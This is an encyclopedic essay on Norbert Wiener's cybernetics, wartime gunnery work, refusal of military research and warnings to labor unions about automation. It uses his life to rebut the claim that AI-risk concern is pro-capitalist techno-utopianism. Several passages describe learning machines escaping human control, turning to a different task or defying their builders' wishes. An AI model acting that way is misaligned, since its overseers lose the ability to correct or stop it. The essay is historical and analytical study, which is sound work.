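# Norbert Wiener's anti-militarist and pro-labor politics and the charge that AI risk concern is pro-capitalist techno-utopianism

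## Wiener, AI risk and the question about its politics

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was one of the first scientists to warn that machines which learn might escape human control. That warning is now part of AI risk concern, the worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some critics trace AI risk concern to the free-market culture of Silicon Valley and say it serves the companies there. Wiener's politics seem to be evidence against this criticism, since he refused to do military research, offered to help labor unions and attacked the profit motive.

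Wiener, a child prodigy, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1913, at eighteen, and worked on the mathematics of random processes, such as the jitter of particles suspended in a fluid. In the Second World War he looked for a way to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that cybernetics grew out of this work. Wiener broke with the military in a public letter in 1947 and published *Cybernetics* in 1948. He then wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a version for readers without mathematics, and *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), on the points where cybernetics touches religion.

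The historian Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reissue of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, wrote that Wiener avoided government or corporate money that might compromise his independence, joined no political group and resigned from the National Academy of Sciences. Most of his scientific colleagues respected his mathematics but otherwise thought him eccentric. But he remained a professor at MIT, which was deeply involved in the partnership between government and science that he criticized.

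### Cybernetics, feedback and learning machines

Wiener made the word "cybernetics" from the Greek *kubernetes*, "steersman", which is also the distant source of the English word "governor". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he explained why he had put control and communication under one name. A person who gives an order sends a message, and to control someone this way, the sender also needs messages back showing that the order was understood and carried out. The same is true of orders given to a machine, so Wiener considered the theory of control, in people, animals or machines, to be part of the theory of messages.

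Wiener compared a music box with a kitten. The figures on the music box dance to a pattern the clockwork sets beforehand, whatever happens in the room. When a kitten bats at a spool and the spool swings left, the kitten catches it with its left paw, because messages from its eyes, muscles and joints keep changing what it does next. Wiener warned against treating every machine as a music box, since newer machines had sense organs of a kind, even if only the photoelectric cell that opened a door for passengers at Pennsylvania Station in New York. He did not claim that such machines were alive, and he dismissed that question as one of words. He extended the comparison to society, which he thought people could understand only by studying the messages that pass within it, and so a branch of engineering came to deal with politics.

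Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action. For example, a safe elevator system opens the outer door only when the car is actually at the floor, not just because the car was ordered there. Otherwise, a delay could leave a passenger stepping into an empty shaft. Feedback can also make matters worse. Wiener described a gun with a mechanism that measures how far the gun lags behind its orders and adds a push to make up the difference. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its mark, the mechanism pulls it back, and the swings may keep growing.

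The elevator and the gun use feedback to correct single movements. Wiener thought feedback from past experience could also change a whole policy of behavior, and he regarded this as a form of learning. A learning machine, then, changes how it acts to score better on a given measure of success.

His standard case was a program that plays checkers, which Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained in some detail. The program gives a number to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and the freedom of the pieces to move. In the simplest version it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. With only two features the sum would be:

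V = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (change in mobility)

Suppose that w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.1. A move that wins a piece but costs four units of mobility scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A quiet move that wins nothing and adds two units of mobility scores 0.2, so the program takes the piece. With fixed weights, it will always make this choice. A program that learns periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have best distinguished wins from losses. If this review raises the mobility weight, w₂, to 0.3, the capture scores −0.2 and the quiet move 0.6, so the program now plays the quiet move without any change by the programmer.

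Wiener distinguished between the preferences builders give a learning machine, which experience can change, and the constraints, which experience cannot change. He observed that a chess machine with the power to learn may turn without notice into a machine that does a totally different task if its builders fail to build in the rules of chess as constraints.

### Loss of control and misuse by the powerful

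Loss of control means that machines act against human purposes and people cannot stop them in time. In cybernetic terms, this is a failure of feedback between people and machine. The people may be able to switch the machine off but learn too late that they should. Wiener warned of this in 1960. Misuse by the powerful is a different worry, that a few people will use machines to control everyone else, with the machines doing exactly what their owners intend.

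Wiener drew this line himself in reply to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on production, markets and public opinion and work out the state's best move, much as a chess program does. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that such a machine was far too crude for anyone to fear that it would gain "autonomous control over humanity". He thought the real danger was that a person or a group would use it to tighten their hold on the rest of the human race. Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and mechanical as if a machine had devised them. But he wrote only that machines could not *yet* deal with the vast range of chance in human affairs, and that this weakness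 had saved people from domination by them "so far".

Mathieu Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, lists three issues on which Wiener took public positions after the war: the nuclear arms race, the new politics of science and the automation of factory work. In all three, the danger comes from what people do with their inventions. Wiener's distrust of generals and employers gave him an obvious reason to fear misuse by the powerful, but it is less obvious that it would lead him to fear loss of control, which even well-meaning engineers could cause.

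The order of events matters. If Wiener had feared only misuse by the powerful, he would be a forerunner of today's critics of the AI companies, and his views would offer little support for the fear that AI systems will escape human control. He temporarily set aside the fear of losing control in the early 1950s, but by 1960 he was presenting it to an audience of scientists.

One remedy is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people really want. The difficulty already appears in the checkers program. Its programmer wants it to win, but it scores positions by pieces and mobility because those can be counted, and a high-scoring position can still lose. Wiener came close to the modern idea when he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Alignment does much more against loss of control than against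 misuse by the powerful. A machine that faithfully pursued its owner's wishes would not turn on its owner, but it would serve a dictator as well as anyone else. Whose wants should count is a political question that engineering cannot settle.

### The critique and the counter-argument

Critics hold that AI risk concern is a product of Silicon Valley's techno-utopianism, the belief that technology, if left to its builders, will bring about an ideal society. They say that people who promise paradise from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work) share an outlook, and often funders, with those who predict it will cause extinction. Both groups treat AGI's arrival as the central event of history and expect its builders to stay in charge of it. They also argue that talk of "safety" helps AI companies gather power and escape accountability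 for the harm they already do.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made this case using TESCREAL, an acronym for a bundle of futurist movements. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had prepared the way for it in 1995 with their phrase "the Californian ideology". On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, mocks company heads who announce that AGI will bring utopia "any day now". Gebru and Torres see the utopia and the apocalypse as two sides of one coin, according to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper.

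Norbert Wiener's life is evidence against the charge that concern about AI risk is pro-capitalist techno-utopianism. He was one of the first scientists to voice that concern, and he was an East Coast anti-militarist who distrusted business. He died thirty-one years before Barbrook and Cameron named the Californian ideology. He refused to help with guided missiles, offered his services to the unions, and in 1950 accused American conservatives of trying to make capitalism supreme throughout the world. He did not expect utopia either. In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), a literary website, he wrote that the future would be an ever more demanding struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. Wiener saw learning machines as a threat without believing in free markets or a coming paradise, so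 the fear does not depend on those beliefs. Dismissing it as Silicon Valley ideology gets the history wrong.

### Influence and anticipation

How much this proves depends on whether Wiener influenced the people who worry about AI risk today, meaning that they got the idea from him, or only anticipated them, meaning that he had it first.

Wiener's own career has examples of both. After coining "cybernetics", he found out that the French physicist Ampère had already used the word, with reference to political science, and that a Polish scientist had used it in another context. Both men anticipated him without influencing him. By contrast, Wiener had read and discussed an earlier work containing the idea that machines might conquer mankind, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), though he considered its remarks on machines "incisive figures of speech" rather than science.

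Similarity between two texts is poor evidence of influence, since two people thinking about the same problem may reach the same answer. Better evidence would be a citation, a borrowed phrase, or some other sign that the later writer had read the earlier one before forming a view. It matters a great deal whether Wiener influenced present-day AI risk concern or only anticipated it. If the founders of AI safety research took the worry from him, then part of AI risk concern descends from an anti-militarist professor in Massachusetts, and the critics have left him out of its history. If he only anticipated them, the later worry may still have developed independently in Silicon Valley, out of the beliefs and money that the critics describe, and his example would show only that a person of very different politics could reach the same conclusion.

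A post on LessWrong, an internet forum at the center of the rationalist movement (the R in TESCREAL), is slight evidence that Wiener anticipated later concern about AI risk rather than influenced it. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a member reported being struck by the "strong overlap" between passages of Wiener's 1960 essay and what the forum had discussed in connection with AI risk. People are seldom struck by such an overlap when they already know where their ideas came from. But this is one reader's reaction, and the writers from whom that reader learned about AI risk may have known the essay for years.

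## From anti-aircraft research to the refusal of military work

Wiener turned against military research only after he had done a good deal of it. In September 1940, while German bombers attacked Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, asking for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use". The National Defense Research Committee, a government body that funded weapons research, gave him a contract to study how to aim anti-aircraft guns. The engineer Julian Bigelow joined him that winter. The historian of science Peter Galison (1994) begins *The Ontology of the Enemy* with Wiener's letter because he thinks the anti-aircraft work left a lasting mark on cybernetics.

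### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell took about twenty seconds to reach a high-flying plane, so the gun crew had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method multiplies the plane's present velocity by the shell's time of flight and adds the result to the plane's present position. But no pilot flies perfectly straight through moving air, and the people tracking the plane make errors. If they misjudge its speed by two yards a second, the shell arrives forty yards off, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only if it was within forty yards of the plane.

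Wiener first tried to design a circuit that anticipated a plane's path almost perfectly, and tested such designs on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine. Designs that predicted well on a straight stretch overshot enormously when the plane turned. In his final report to the committee, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) described prediction as a compromise between accuracy and stability, and used the statistics of past flights to look for the best one.

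He began by recording a plane's path, taking its position once a second as two horizontal coordinates and treating each separately. Call one of them X, so that X(n) is its value at second n. From the record he estimated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the values at one moment go with the values some seconds later:

φ(m) = average over n of X(n) × X(n+m)

Here m is the lag in seconds. If φ(m) is nearly as large as φ(0), the present reading is a good guide to the reading m seconds from now. The prediction itself is a weighted sum of the latest eleven readings:

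X′(n+20) = Y₀X(n) + Y₁X(n−1) + … + Y₁₀X(n−10)

X′(n+20) is the predicted value twenty seconds ahead, X(n) to X(n−10) cover the last ten seconds of flight, and Y₀ to Y₁₀ are the weights. A set of weights like this is a filter. The best filter, by Wiener's definition, makes the mean squared error as small as possible:

E = average over n of [X(n+20) − X′(n+20)]²

Calculus turns this into eleven equations, one for each j from 0 to 10:

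Y₀φ(j) + Y₁φ(j−1) + … + Y₁₀φ(j−10) = φ(20+j)

A lag and its negative have the same autocorrelation, so φ(−3) equals φ(3). Once the engineer has the autocorrelations, he can solve the equations for the weights without knowing anything about the pilot or the aircraft. With a single weight, the solution is Y₀ = φ(20)/φ(0). Suppose X is the plane's sideways distance from its general course, and φ(20) is half of φ(0). Then the best guess is that a plane now 100 yards to the left will be 50 yards to the left in twenty seconds. The crew predicts both coordinates this way and aims at the resulting point.

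In practice, Wiener worked with the changes in the plane's position from one second to the next. He separated slow variations, which he attributed to the plane, from quick ones, which he attributed to the people tracking it.

Wiener knew that gunners wanted hits and that squared error was a poor substitute. A shell that bursts a hundred yards from the plane is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away, yet squaring makes the second miss count about 310 times as much. He kept the measure because he could find no way to do the mathematics with hits. The checkers program in his 1960 essay has the same gap between measure and purpose. In 1942 he treated that gap only as a technical nuisance.

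Bigelow simulated flight in the laboratory. A spot of light moved across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with another spot, using a deliberately misleading control. Nobody could do this accurately, so the operator produced a wandering track rather like an aircraft's. A circuit adjusted to the statistics of earlier runs predicted such tracks to a significant degree. The committee then wanted to know how real planes flew, so Wiener and Bigelow toured military and industrial sites to collect data. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, gave them records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304.

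The competing "memory-point" method draws a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its present one and extends it for twenty seconds. If X(n) is the position at second n, the prediction is 3X(n) − 2X(n−10). On flight 303, from which Wiener had computed his weights, his statistical method had a smaller mean squared error and came closer to the plane 67 percent of the time, but it scored only two more hits. On flight 304, with the weights from flight 303, it scored five fewer hits than the memory-point method.

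In January 1943 Wiener submitted another test using data from both flights. It included an older version of the straight-line method, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, which starts its line from a fixed point in the past. The table shows the hits over about 165 seconds of each flight.

| Method | Flight 303 | Flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed past point (Bode) | 6 | 35 |
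| Straight line from the point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Bode's method with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The statistical correction greatly improved Bode's method, but it scored 72 hits in all against 77 for the simple ten-second line. Wiener concluded that predictors for long-range guns had reached the point of diminishing returns, mainly because a plane had twenty seconds to change what it was doing. He expected his mathematics to show an advantage at shorter times of flight, but there it would compete with small rapid-firing guns that needed no elaborate instrument. A proper design would have required records of dozens or hundreds of flights, and he saw no prospect of a great improvement in time for the war.

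The anti-aircraft project ended because it yielded too little, and Wiener stated no moral objection to it. He "most definitely" recommended that the armed services continue the study in their long-term program. His refusal of military work after the war was a change of mind, as he had never been a pacifist doing war work reluctantly.

### Galison on the enemy pilot

In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the same title as the earlier article, Galison discusses what he argues cybernetics took from this work. Wartime Americans often pictured the Japanese as subhuman, and bomber crews thought of the people far below as anonymous, but Wiener pictured a calculating opponent much like himself. The gunner could not see or talk to the enemy pilot, so Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a black box, a device that an engineer describes by its inputs and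 outputs. He modeled the box as a servomechanism, a machine that uses feedback to correct itself, as a thermostat or a self-guided torpedo does.

Wiener then extended his model of the pilot to the gunner on the ground, who also had delays and habits, and from there to people in general. In a 1943 paper, he and his colleagues defined purposeful behavior as behavior that an observer can interpret as directed to a goal, so the definition did not require a private mental state called intention. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that, on this definition, a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve might count as having a purpose. Wiener and a colleague accepted that a roulette wheel weighted to favor one number was purposeful, but they called it passive, unlike an active machine such as the predictor.

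Galison holds that cybernetics retained meaning from its military origins. In the 1994 article, as quoted in a reader's notes on the annotation service Hypothesis, he wrote of a meaning "indissolubly tied" to its genealogy, and traced cybernetic devices to the wartime vision of the pilot as a servomechanism. This is a mild form of genealogical argument, which judges an idea by where it came from. In the interview Galison is more cautious. He accepts that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used cybernetics to study society, not to attack anyone. He also rejects the extreme view that borrowing one element of a movement means taking on all of it. But he warns that people who adopt cybernetics acquire more than a convenient way to blur the line between humans and machines.

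Wiener's own reports only partly fit this picture. Galison describes a device that began each time with no data and learned the habits of one particular pilot during the flight. But in the tests on flights 303 and 304, Wiener computed the weights beforehand from recorded flights, so this was not a learning machine. The pilot he modeled was not especially cunning either. He told the committee that a pilot who deliberately dodged at ten thousand feet or more flew too curved a path for useful prediction, and that he could hope to predict only a pilot who tried to fly straight and failed.

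Galison's broader point still holds after these corrections, since Wiener did go from a gunnery problem to a theory of people. But this history makes it harder to judge ideas by their origins. Anyone who condemns AI risk concern for its origins in Silicon Valley would also have to condemn Wiener's science for its origins in gunnery, even though Wiener later refused to work with the kind of institution that had paid for it.

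### The letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*

The atomic bombs changed Wiener's mind. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he saw Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an example of what happens when scientists work in secret for military and industrial authorities, and he feared worse from computers and automatic machinery in the same hands. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, where he wrote that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at no immediate risk to themselves. He had decided to move "from a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity".

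His chance came when a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company, Boeing according to Triclot, asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. The paper was probably the monograph on prediction theory that the committee had printed privately. Wiener's reply appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that scholars had by custom always given information to anyone who seriously wanted it. But he argued that the government's policy, "say in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki", had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that the custom needed limits once a scientist became "an arbiter of life and death", and that scientists should set those limits intelligently.

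He then attacked the military's wartime restrictions, which had kept scientists on related projects, and even on the same project, from talking to one another. Continuing them in peacetime, he wrote, would make scientists totally irresponsible and finally kill science. He admitted that his own proposal to withhold information might sound arbitrary, but answered, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". He thought the builders of the atomic bomb had ended by giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

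Wiener's claim about missiles was his boldest and weakest. He wrote that their only practical use was "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and that they gave civilians at home no protection. The only effect he could imagine was to extend the kamikaze way of fighting to whole nations. He did not discuss deterrence, the argument that a country may prevent an attack by being able to answer it. Nor did he consider that a missile can be steered at a bomber, as his own predictor was supposed to help aim a shell at one. His moral argument does not depend on this claim, because someone who thinks missiles have defensive uses may still refuse to help build them if he distrusts the people who will control them.

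The letter ends with a promise that is often read as firmer than it was. Triclot writes that Wiener "swears" not to publish such work, but Wiener wrote only that he did "not expect to publish" future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". The word "irresponsible" leaves open whether he thought any militarists were responsible. He had already told the researcher to request the paper from the government, which owned it. The man could get it with enough effort, so Wiener could "only protest *pro forma*". He was glad that the paper was hard to find because this let him raise the moral question, and he was bringing the letter to the attention of other scientists so that they could decide for themselves. The refusal was useless as a way to stop a missile, but Wiener meant it as a public example.

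### The symposium withdrawal

In the same month Wiener withdrew from a conference on computing. Ginger Strand, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, writes that the withdrawal made national news and that he objected to the event's military funding. She places the event at MIT, but the symposium that fits her description took place at Harvard. According to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, a 1947 report, Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance held it jointly from January 7 to 10 in the university's new Computation Laboratory, and 336 people took part.

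Wiener appears in neither the program nor the list of registrants, which is consistent with his having canceled. Bigelow attended, as did Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Strand may place the event at MIT because Wiener worked there and several MIT men spoke or chaired sessions. The visitors saw the Mark II calculator, which Harvard was assembling for the Navy's proving ground, and heard a talk on firing tables. The Navy was thus both host and customer at the event Wiener refused to have anything to do with.

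### Objections from the left and from the lecture platform

The letter made a strong impression on scientists at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, according to Strand. Many in the scientists' movement for international control of atomic weapons admired it, but it also disturbed people who believed that knowledge belonged to everyone. Kurt Vonnegut worked at the company, and his brother's cloud-seeding research at the laboratory had attracted the interest of generals. Vonnegut wrote a story about a professor with telekinetic powers who slips away from the generals during a weapons test and leaves a manifesto promising to enforce peace from then on. Few real scientists followed Wiener's example. An account republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, dates the failure of the scientists' campaign to the spring of 1947, when many were already returning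 to weapons laboratories.

That spring James Fenwick wrote two columns on the letter in *Labor Action*, a Trotskyist newspaper. In the first of them, Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, praised Wiener as an honest and courageous man. A week later Fenwick called the refusal "an honorable act" of limited usefulness, and raised several objections:

- Nobody can tell which discoveries will be of military use in the future, so a scientist who withholds some data should, to be consistent, withhold all of it.
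- Wiener had no good reason to condemn missiles while accepting the bombing of whole districts in "normal" war.
- Scientists, including Einstein, had brought the possibility of an atomic bomb to the government's attention, so the military did not deserve all the blame.
- Research had become too expensive for individuals. Only big business and the state could pay for it, and only socialism would free scientists from serving them.

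Fenwick therefore saw in Wiener's refusal "a brave but utopian gesture". Some of this criticism is mistaken. Wiener did not condone area bombing anywhere in the letter, and he said himself that scientists had put power into the wrong hands. The objection about future uses is harder to answer, since his own mathematics of prediction had no obvious moral character until someone wanted it for missiles. He seems to have recognized the strength of this objection. Triclot reports that Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself. He later reasoned that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences, and that it was better to publicize the inventions as much as possible.

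The philosopher Henry D. Aiken (not Howard Aiken, who directed Harvard's Computation Laboratory) made a different objection when he debated Wiener at Harvard in October 1950. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Attach Misuses of Ethical Scientific Aims* reported the debate, which drew about 400 people. Aiken said he would favor a refusal by every scientist in the world, but that this was "obviously Utopian and impossible". He concluded that individual scientists had no right to gag themselves while their government believed that arming the country served freedom and peace. Wiener replied that scientists "cannot put their heads under bushel baskets and freely accept the orders of others", and that they must not be "milked dry and then hung like witch doctors".

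Aiken's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Even if universal refusal is impossible, one person may still have the right to refuse, as conscientious objectors do without expecting to abolish armies. Aiken's appeal to the government's judgment is stronger. Wiener would not accept censorship in which he had no say, but the public could make the same complaint about his decision to withhold his work. Wiener's best answer was that he had published his reasons where voters could read them, and that the government already owned everything he withheld. *Arms and the Man*, in the American left-wing magazine *Dissent*, put Aiken's worry in Cold War terms, asking whether abstaining from weapons work was "hopelessly idealistic" when the survival of civilization was at stake.

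### Military money and "megabuck" science

Wiener went on to criticize how the country organized and paid for research. In August 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal of the scientists' movement, published his article arguing that the armed services were not fit "almoners", or givers of alms, for science. *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947) discussed the same subject in that issue. Wiener's follow-up article of November 1948, "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", was angrier. Strand quotes him as writing that the independent scientist was becoming "a morally irresponsible stooge in a science factory" even faster than he had expected. He still saw no reason to hand over his results if he thought people would misuse them, whether the person asking was an army officer or "the kept scientist of a great corporation". His 1947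 letter had been about militarists, but he now distrusted employers on the same grounds.

According to Triclot, Wiener wrote many articles against the arms race until the Korean War broke out in the summer of 1950. "H-Bomb: Too Damn Close" appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* that July. Wiener opposed the hydrogen bomb and supported an international agreement on atomic energy. Both were standard positions of the Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the atomic bomb project, although he did not share all of the federation's views.

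His criticism of large-scale science was more distinctive. In "Science: The Megabuck Era", published in *The New Republic* in January 1958, he wrote about administrators who divided research into small pieces and kept scientists apart for the sake of military secrecy. In a similar talk at Wabash College in Indiana, which *Time* reported, he said that young scientists had gone straight into narrow war jobs without learning what the whole problem was, and that commercial firms, already secretive toward their competitors, had found support in the military's example. "The scientist is valued in accordance with the amount of money that he spends," he complained. He was partly objecting to war, but he also thought the system produced bad science and poor citizens, who had nothing left for public life after their supervised routine work.

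Triclot distinguishes four levels in Wiener's political commitment, according to how closely each was tied to his science:

1. An "external" commitment, as in his articles on the arms race, where he spoke as one well-known scientist among many and had no special expertise.
2. The inventor's responsibility for his invention. In a passage of *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, described the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control, and this is why he felt obliged to warn the labor unions about automatic factories.
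3. Political arguments in the vocabulary of information, for example that what science now knows about information requires a change in intellectual property rights. Wiener nevertheless rejected mathematical formulas for politics, which he thought simplistic and reactionary.
4. The choice of what to research and how. Wiener left computer science, where most of the money came from the military or agencies close to it, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

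The last of these bears most directly on Galison's thesis. Triclot reads the alliance of cybernetics with biology and the social sciences as Wiener's way out of militarized research, and thinks it helps explain why cybernetics and artificial intelligence parted in the mid-1950s. Galison, by contrast, thinks cybernetics kept the military's way of seeing people, while Triclot thinks Wiener tried to make it a democratic alternative to military science. Both can be right, because Galison is describing the concepts and Triclot the choice of projects. A doctor who uses feedback theory to design an artificial hand still treats the wearer as a self-correcting system, as the gunnery work treated people, but does so for the wearer's benefit.

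### What refusal cost, and who paid for MIT

By refusing military work, Wiener mainly lost influence. Technology and Society, drawing on the historian Ronald Kline, reports that he took no grants from the Department of Defense and so had to stand aside while his own field grew in two military-funded laboratories, one at the University of Illinois and the other, the Research Laboratory of Electronics, at his own university, MIT. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner to head its new cybernetics unit. Wiener kept his professorship, traveled widely and went on publishing, so he gave up much less than a young scientist without a permanent post would have.

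The military still funded research around him. Fenwick put the combined wartime research contracts of Harvard, MIT and Columbia at more than $200 million, and the funding continued after the war. An appendix to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* lists the computers that the government was helping to pay for at the beginning of 1947. One was an electronic machine that engineers at MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory were building for the Navy. It was to form part of a large flight simulator for guided missiles, the weapon that Wiener had refused to help with that same month.

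## Wiener's approach to the labor unions on automation

Wiener refused to help the military mostly by withholding his work. He thought this would not be enough with factory automation, so he also tried to warn the people who stood to lose their jobs. According to David Noble's history *Forces of Production* (1984), he had some sympathy for the labor movement from his youth, when he covered the textile strikes in Lawrence, Massachusetts, as a journalist.

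In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, Wiener claimed that engineers could build the automatic factory once they put as much effort into it as they had into wartime radar. He had contacted one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation that included the auto workers. They gave him "a very intelligent and sympathetic hearing", but neither he nor they could take the matter further. Wiener thought union officials knew a great deal about shop disputes and wages but were unprepared for the question of whether their members' work would continue to exist. As he saw it, they went straight from the exacting life of a workman to that of an administrator. People with a broader education seldom wanted a union career, and the unions did not welcome those who did.

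Wiener also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. According to Greg Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, the official more or less ignored him, although the prediction came true. Wiener later wrote that the man came "too directly from the workbench" to think far ahead about his craft. The criticism has some merit, but union members elect their officers to win the next contract. An officer who neglected that work to plan for future automation could lose his post, and then he could do nothing about automation either.

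### The essay of 1949

In 1949 the *New York Times* invited Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts how the article was lost. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for another. In August an editor decided to combine the two and asked Wiener to resend the first. Wiener was traveling in Mexico, the draft was in his office at MIT, and he gave up the project. The scholar Anders Fernstedt found the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the *Times* printed excerpts the following May.

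Wiener's eight-page typescript *The Machine Age* (1949) begins with arithmetic. Multiplying on paper means following memorized rules that leave no room for judgment. An abacus replaces the written figures with beads, a desk calculator has some of the rules built into its mechanism, and an electronic computer does the same thing much faster. So machines take over work that was already routine when people did it, and Wiener concluded that a machine could do anything people could do "in a clear and intelligible way". He expected this to reduce the value of routine factory workers until they were "not worth hiring at any price". If factory owners kept valuing people as they did then, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

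The essay then turns to loss of control, where Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked, which might differ from what people ought to ask. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He thought machines that learned from experience would be riskier still, because each degree of independence people gave them was also a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes".

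Wiener complained about employers and expressed his fear of machines escaping human control in the same short article, eleven years before his better-known essay of 1960. This makes it hard to argue that he began to fear losing control only after his political period. But the draft stayed in an archive until 2012, so it cannot have influenced anyone who formed a view of AI risk before then.

### The letter to Walter Reuther

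In the spring of 1949 Philip Alger of General Electric's industrial controls department in Schenectady, New York, visited Wiener to ask for advice on servomechanisms. Wiener refused to help and declined an invitation to speak there. In May another General Electric man asked him to lecture to the company's engineers in Lynn, Massachusetts, and he refused again. Noble thinks these requests made Wiener consider keeping silent, as he had with the military, until he realized that others would keep talking even if he did not.

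On August 13 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). Noble (1995), in *Progress without People*, reprints the letter together with Reuther's answer. Wiener explained that a leading corporation had asked him whether it should start making servomechanisms, and that he had turned it down "unconditionally". He then set out for the union the technical advice he would have given the company. The design is a feedback loop:

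1. Thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments take readings, which the apparatus turns into numbers.
2. A small, cheap, high-speed computer works out what to do next, following instructions on a tape.
3. Motors turn shafts according to the computer's results.
4. Other sensors measure how the shafts have actually moved and report this to the computer, which corrects any error.

Adapting this equipment to a particular industry meant "taping" it, now called programming. Taping took skill, but manufacturers could mass-produce the equipment and sell it to many kinds of plant. Wiener expected the equipment to lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the automobile assembly line as an example. With industry as it then was, he wrote, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment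 might come within two years if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had gone into the armed forces.

The electrical workers' union in Schenectady had already called a meeting of jobless General Electric workers for August 8, five days before Wiener wrote. Electrical Union News (1949) reported that the union's districts wanted 100,000 signatures on a petition for public works and better unemployment insurance. Wiener was predicting something much worse than the ordinary recession the country was in.

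Wiener offered Reuther two courses and promised to support either without payment. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines, with the profits going to an organization that worked for labor. Or it could decide that "the complete suppression" of the ideas was best. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labor policy, but he admitted that he knew of none he could trust that was strong enough to keep control of the results.

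Wiener decided against keeping quiet because the ideas were "very much in the air", and he was right. In 1946 *Fortune* had published "Machines Without Men", in which Brown and Leaver urged managers to adopt automatic factories and praised machines that never felt hunger or fatigue and never asked for higher wages. They expected "waves of temporary unemployment", followed by better jobs, higher pay and a working week of two or three days. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, a General Electric engineer in Schenectady, to start work on automatic machine tools.

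Wiener's offer to support suppression is harder to understand, because he had written in *Cybernetics* that scientists did not even have the choice of suppressing these developments, since suppression would only hand them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He may have thought a large union could do what a lone scientist could not, because it could strike against machines its members did not want, but the letter does not explain this. Even a successful strike would have kept the machines out of some factories while others adopted them. This is an old argument against resisting machinery. The economist David Ricardo, as Noble describes him, sympathized with the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century but warned that workers who refused new machines could lose all their jobs to competitors. Noble answers that companies now adopt the machines and then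 move abroad anyway.

Noble's account of machine tools shows what a union could have gained by sharing in their design. General Electric worked on a method called record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape, which then repeated them. In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer in an office described every movement in numbers, so no machinist's skill was needed. General Electric dropped record-playback, and numerical control prevailed with money from the Air Force. A writer of the time attributed record-playback's failure to the way it made tapes. Noble thinks managers also disliked a method that left machinists in control. A union that owned part of a machine company would have had reason to continue developing record-playback.

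### Why competing with a machine resembles competing with a slave

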